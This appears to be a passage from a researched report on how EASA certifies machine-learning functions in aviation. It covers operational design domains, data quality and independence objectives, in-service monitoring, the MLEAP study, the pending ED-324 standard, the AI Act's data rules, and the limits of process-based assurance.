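|---|---|
| Requirements | Define the ODD and write data quality requirements |
| Data management | Collect, label and prepare the data, then split and verify the datasets |
| Learning | Train the model and verify the result |
| Implementation | Convert the model for the aircraft's hardware and verify it again |
| Independent verification | Check the data and the learning once more, independently |

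Engineers still use conventional methods for the system's requirements, at the top of the W-shaped process. EASA calls the new activities below that level *learning assurance*. The rest of the system goes through an ordinary V-shaped process in parallel.

### What EASA asks about the domain

Under Objective DA-03, applicants should define the parameters of the ODD for each ML constituent and, where possible, trace each one to the operational domain of the whole system. Some parameters, such as camera blur caused by vibration, have no counterpart there. For these, a reviewer has to rely on the engineers' knowledge of the sensor.

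In Objective DA-07, EASA asks applicants to validate the ODD. It expects experts in both the wider system and the ML constituent to review the parameters, their ranges and the dependencies between them, along with conditions described in words, such as the weather or the time of year. Expert review is a sensible way to find a missing parameter, but it cannot prove that the list is complete.

EASA expects industry standards to provide the detailed method for defining parameters. In early 2026 the relevant standard was not yet final, which explains Werner and Christensen's complaint that developers have too little guidance.

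The guidance also allows engineers to narrow the ODD to the conditions in which the model performs well enough, and suggests that reaching the required performance could be a reason to stop refining it. This is reasonable for a model that clearly fails in fog, but it can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose a model has an error rate of 1% in each of ten visibility bands, and the developers test it on 100 images from each. Three or four of the bands will probably show no errors by chance. If the developers then restrict the ODD to those bands, the model will have no recorded errors, although its true error rate is still 1%. They would need to test it on new images to find this out.

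### Data requirements, labels and independence

Objective DA-04 covers the data quality requirements. EASA bases these on ED-76A, the European equivalent of DO-200B, the aeronautical database standard that the DEEL engineers examined in 2020. EASA keeps that standard's seven properties and adds the quality of annotations and any necessary manipulation of the data, such as anonymisation. It also pairs completeness with representativeness.

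The objective lets the applicant set the thresholds. One company could require 500 images of wet runways and another 5,000, and both would have written a requirement. An assessor would have to judge whether each number was high enough for the function.

The applicant must write, review and refine separate requirements for labels. People or software may label the data, but the labels must meet the data quality requirements. If the data do not cover the ODD well enough, developers may alter existing images, for instance by rotating or cropping them, or add synthetic ones.

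EASA is less strict about splitting data than the DEEL standard of 2020, which prohibited any overlap between training and test data. EASA expects strict independence for more critical functions but might accept some overlap for less critical ones. For example, a model that is wrong on 2% of new images and never wrong on its training images will have a measured error rate of 1.5% if a quarter of the test images are also in the training set. An assessor could correct for this if the developers recorded which images were shared, but it would be simpler to leave those images out of the test set.

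Two further objectives cover requirements that emerge during development. Under DA-08, developers should report these to the engineers responsible for the system and its safety assessment, and under DA-09 they should validate each one and determine its effects. For example, LARD is restricted to clear daylight because of the choice of image generator. In a certification project, that choice would affect when the aircraft could use the function, so the data team would have to report it to the system and safety engineers.

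### Monitoring in service

EASA wants applicants to plan for monitoring before they train a model. Under objective DA-02, the requirements for an ML constituent must include monitoring its ODD and performance, detecting out-of-distribution inputs, and recording data. EASA therefore treats leaving the ODD and receiving an out-of-distribution input as separate problems, and the runway-monitor experiments support this distinction.

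The applicant can use the recordings to check whether the system performs as well in service as it did in testing, and to keep the safety assessment up to date. Investigators can examine them after an accident. The recordings can also reveal *drift*, a gradual change in the operating environment that makes the training data less relevant. For example, if airports repainted their runway markings in a new style, a camera system might perform worse each year even though nobody had changed the model.

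### The MLEAP study

In its objectives, EASA asks applicants to show that data are complete and representative, but in Issue 2 it left many of the methods for doing so to further research. Airbus Protect, LNE and the software company Numalis examined the available methods in a €1.475 million project called Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), which ran from May 2022 to May 2024. According to EASA, the European Commission funded the project through Horizon Europe and delegated its management to the agency. The findings are the consortium's own and do not bind EASA.

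The MLEAP project's three tasks were to assess data, assess how well models handle new inputs, and test the models' robustness. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) describes three aviation use cases, with models and data from Airbus projects or public sources.

| Use case | Data | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing air traffic control instructions | Speech | At most 10% of words wrong, despite noise and different accents |
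| Finding dents and lightning damage on aircraft | Images | 95% accuracy |
| Collision avoidance for drones (ACAS Xu) | Tables of numbers | Reproduce the existing lookup tables |

For the data task, the consortium first identified more than 15 factors that affect completeness and representativeness, in three groups: technical requirements that shape the ODD, the development process, and other aspects of data quality. It then used these factors to organise more than 80 references, including academic methods and industrial tools, and drew up a selection grid of the methods it considered applicable to the project. The grid is neither exhaustive nor an official list of acceptable methods.

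The consortium tested as many of these methods as it could, in three stages. It started with small datasets, mainly to learn the tools and check that its own implementations worked. It then used larger datasets that its researchers knew well, so that they could tell whether a result made sense. Finally, it tried the methods on the aviation use cases.

The methods gave some useful information about the collision-avoidance tables and about images, but no helpful results for speech, which the researchers had converted into lists of numbers called embeddings. The consortium dismissed few methods outright and called the overall results encouraging.

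Even so, no method could isolate the effect of even a few of the factors, although ideally engineers would measure each one separately. Most of the methods were designed for other purposes and gave little direct, quantifiable information about completeness or representativeness. If a runway dataset scores poorly, the cause could be too few images of snow, badly chosen airports or an ODD that omits a condition, and each problem needs a different remedy. The consortium calls the information from all the methods "fuzzy" and concludes that experts have to interpret it. Confiance.ai's metrics have a similar weakness, since several can give a good score to a dataset that lacks a required condition.

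The consortium recommends that engineers use the ODD to specify the data before collecting them, then use the trained model's behaviour to find gaps and biases they did not anticipate. If a damage detector often misses dents near rivets, for example, the engineers might collect more images of such dents. Such a pattern could reveal a condition that nobody had listed, provided the condition appears somewhere in the data. The engineers would have to look for these patterns in data outside the final test dataset.

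#### What the other tasks add

The consortium also tested generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model may do on new data than on the data already used to assess it. Some methods gave precise bounds for moderately sized networks, but the results for deep networks were inconclusive. These results favour functions like ACAS Xu, which can use small networks, over camera functions, which usually need deep ones. The bounds also depend on assumptions about the quality of the data, so they cannot make up for a dataset that does not represent the ODD.

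Overall accuracy can also hide important failures. The consortium asks what a score of 95% means if nobody knows how the 5% of errors are distributed. If lightning strikes cause 5% of the damage on a fleet, a detector could find 95% of all damage and still miss all the lightning damage. If a speech system gets 10% of words wrong and the errors are independent, it will transcribe only about 28% of 12-word instructions perfectly. Some of those errors would be harmless, but a wrong digit in an altitude might not be.

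The consortium found that mathematical proofs of robustness mostly work only near particular inputs. A proof might show that slightly brightening one runway image does not change the output, but that would reveal little about a different runway. Statistical tests can cover more varied inputs but cannot try them all, so the consortium recommends combining methods.

### The missing standard

The joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International has been writing ED-324/ARP6983, the aviation standard for machine learning, since 2019. EUROCAE lists Sandrine Serres of Airbus and Fateh Kaakai of Thales as the chairs of its working group, and both companies would be likely users of the standard. Companies normally supply much of the expertise for technical standards in aviation, but having likely users as chairs makes the authority's own review more important.

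The committee published a statement of concerns in April 2021 and a taxonomy in December 2024. In August 2025, EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September. Also in August, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026. But EUROCAE (2026) still listed ED-324 among the standards under development in its annual report, posted in June 2026.

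Cappi and colleagues checked LARD against four data requirements from an earlier draft. These requirements set no numerical thresholds for coverage, so they leave assessors with the same difficulty as EASA's objectives do.

The guidance would still be incomplete after publication. EUROCAE planned two more reports for June 2027, one of supporting information and one on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Reports on human factors and information security were planned for December 2026.

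### From guidance to regulation

EASA is writing binding rules in two steps. It published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and covers systems that assist people (Level 1) or work with them (Level 2). Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that a second proposal will connect this general framework to existing aviation regulations. An aircraft maker would therefore need more than the first proposal to determine which rules apply to a camera that finds runways.

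EASA planned a three-month consultation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, but comments closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency had not yet published its responses. EASA had also not yet issued the second proposal it had announced for 2026. It normally publishes comments with its replies, and the comments would show what companies such as Airbus and Thales want to change.

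EASA's concept papers have moved ahead of the rules. A proposed Issue 03, released in June 2026 and open for comment until 12 August, extends the guidance to Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which relies on explicit rules and logic. EASA (2026) notes that Level 3 could allow operations in which the human user is remote or absent. An ODD would matter even more in those operations, since no pilot would be on hand to notice when conditions fell outside it.

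#### The AI Act's rule on data

Article 10(3) of the EU AI Act requires the training, validation and test datasets of high-risk systems to be relevant, "sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for their intended purpose. The Act does not define "complete", which could refer to coverage or to missing values. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but Article 10(3) does not apply directly to aircraft. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that future rules on AI safety components must take the high-risk requirements into account. EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* make this the first objective of the rulemaking. The data requirements will therefore bind aircraft makers only when those aviation rules apply, and in the form those rules set.

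### Approvals

EASA has applied parts of its guidance to learned perception functions, including a visual landing system with Daedalean and an automatic taxiing system with Boeing. EASA presents these as demonstrations that apply the guidelines only partially, and they do not amount to approval of a product for service.

In its September 2026 account for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA said AI was moving into practical use and listed areas that companies were exploring, including pilot assistance. It named no approved perception function and expected early uses to be "incremental rather than dramatic". The systems shown at its AI event that month support this view, and none of those AVweb describes replaces a pilot's vision during landing. One helps crews compare options, another analyses safety reports, and a third helps engineers with certification requirements.

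### Does following the process make a system safe?

The best argument for process-based rules is that they expose the assumptions behind a test score. If developers report an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a reviewer needs to know which runways, weather and camera it applies to. A written ODD and traceable data provide this information. The reviewer can ask why the test dataset has no wet runways and insist that the developers add some or exclude wet runways from the ODD. Without these records, the score might be accurate but apply to the wrong operation.

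However, two companies could follow the same process and produce equally good documents, yet end up with models whose error rates differ by a factor of 100. A reviewer could tell from the documents that both teams had worked carefully, but not which aircraft was safer.

Conventional software certification also relies heavily on process, because engineers cannot credibly measure a failure rate of one per billion hours by testing. But a learned model will probably make some errors even if everyone follows the process perfectly, so its developers also have to measure how many remain.

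EASA requires both kinds of evidence. Its definition of learning assurance covers finding and correcting errors in the learning process, but the ML constituent must also meet its requirements "at a specified level of performance". In its advice to other authorities, EASA suggests asking whether the validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how it supports the safety assessment. This answers the objection in principle, but a very low error rate is no easier to demonstrate, and the DEEL formula still requires the same number of test images.

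EASA also wants the amount of evidence to depend on the risk, and gives the example of AI tools that aviation organisations use in their work. If someone fully and independently checks a tool's output, the tool may not need formal qualification. An inspector who examines the whole aircraft anyway could use a damage detector as a second opinion on fairly modest evidence. If the inspector looks only where the detector points, the detector needs much stronger evidence, because the inspector will miss any damage it misses. The first AI rules fit this approach. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reports that they leave room for "controlled experimentation" in lower-risk areas.

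In-service monitoring adds evidence that developers cannot get beforehand, but it accumulates slowly. To show with 95% confidence that a function fails less than once in a million hours, a fleet would need about 3 million hours without a failure. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each using the function for 3,000 hours a year, would take ten years. Showing that it fails less than once in a billion hours would take the same fleet 10,000 years. Monitoring could expose a bad system much sooner, so it is better at limiting harm than at confirming that a failure is extremely rare.

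EASA concedes that current technology may be unable to meet some of its objectives for the most critical functions, and it expects to limit how critical a learned function can be. This is the most convincing part of its approach, because it does not treat following a process as a substitute for a failure rate that nobody can demonstrate.
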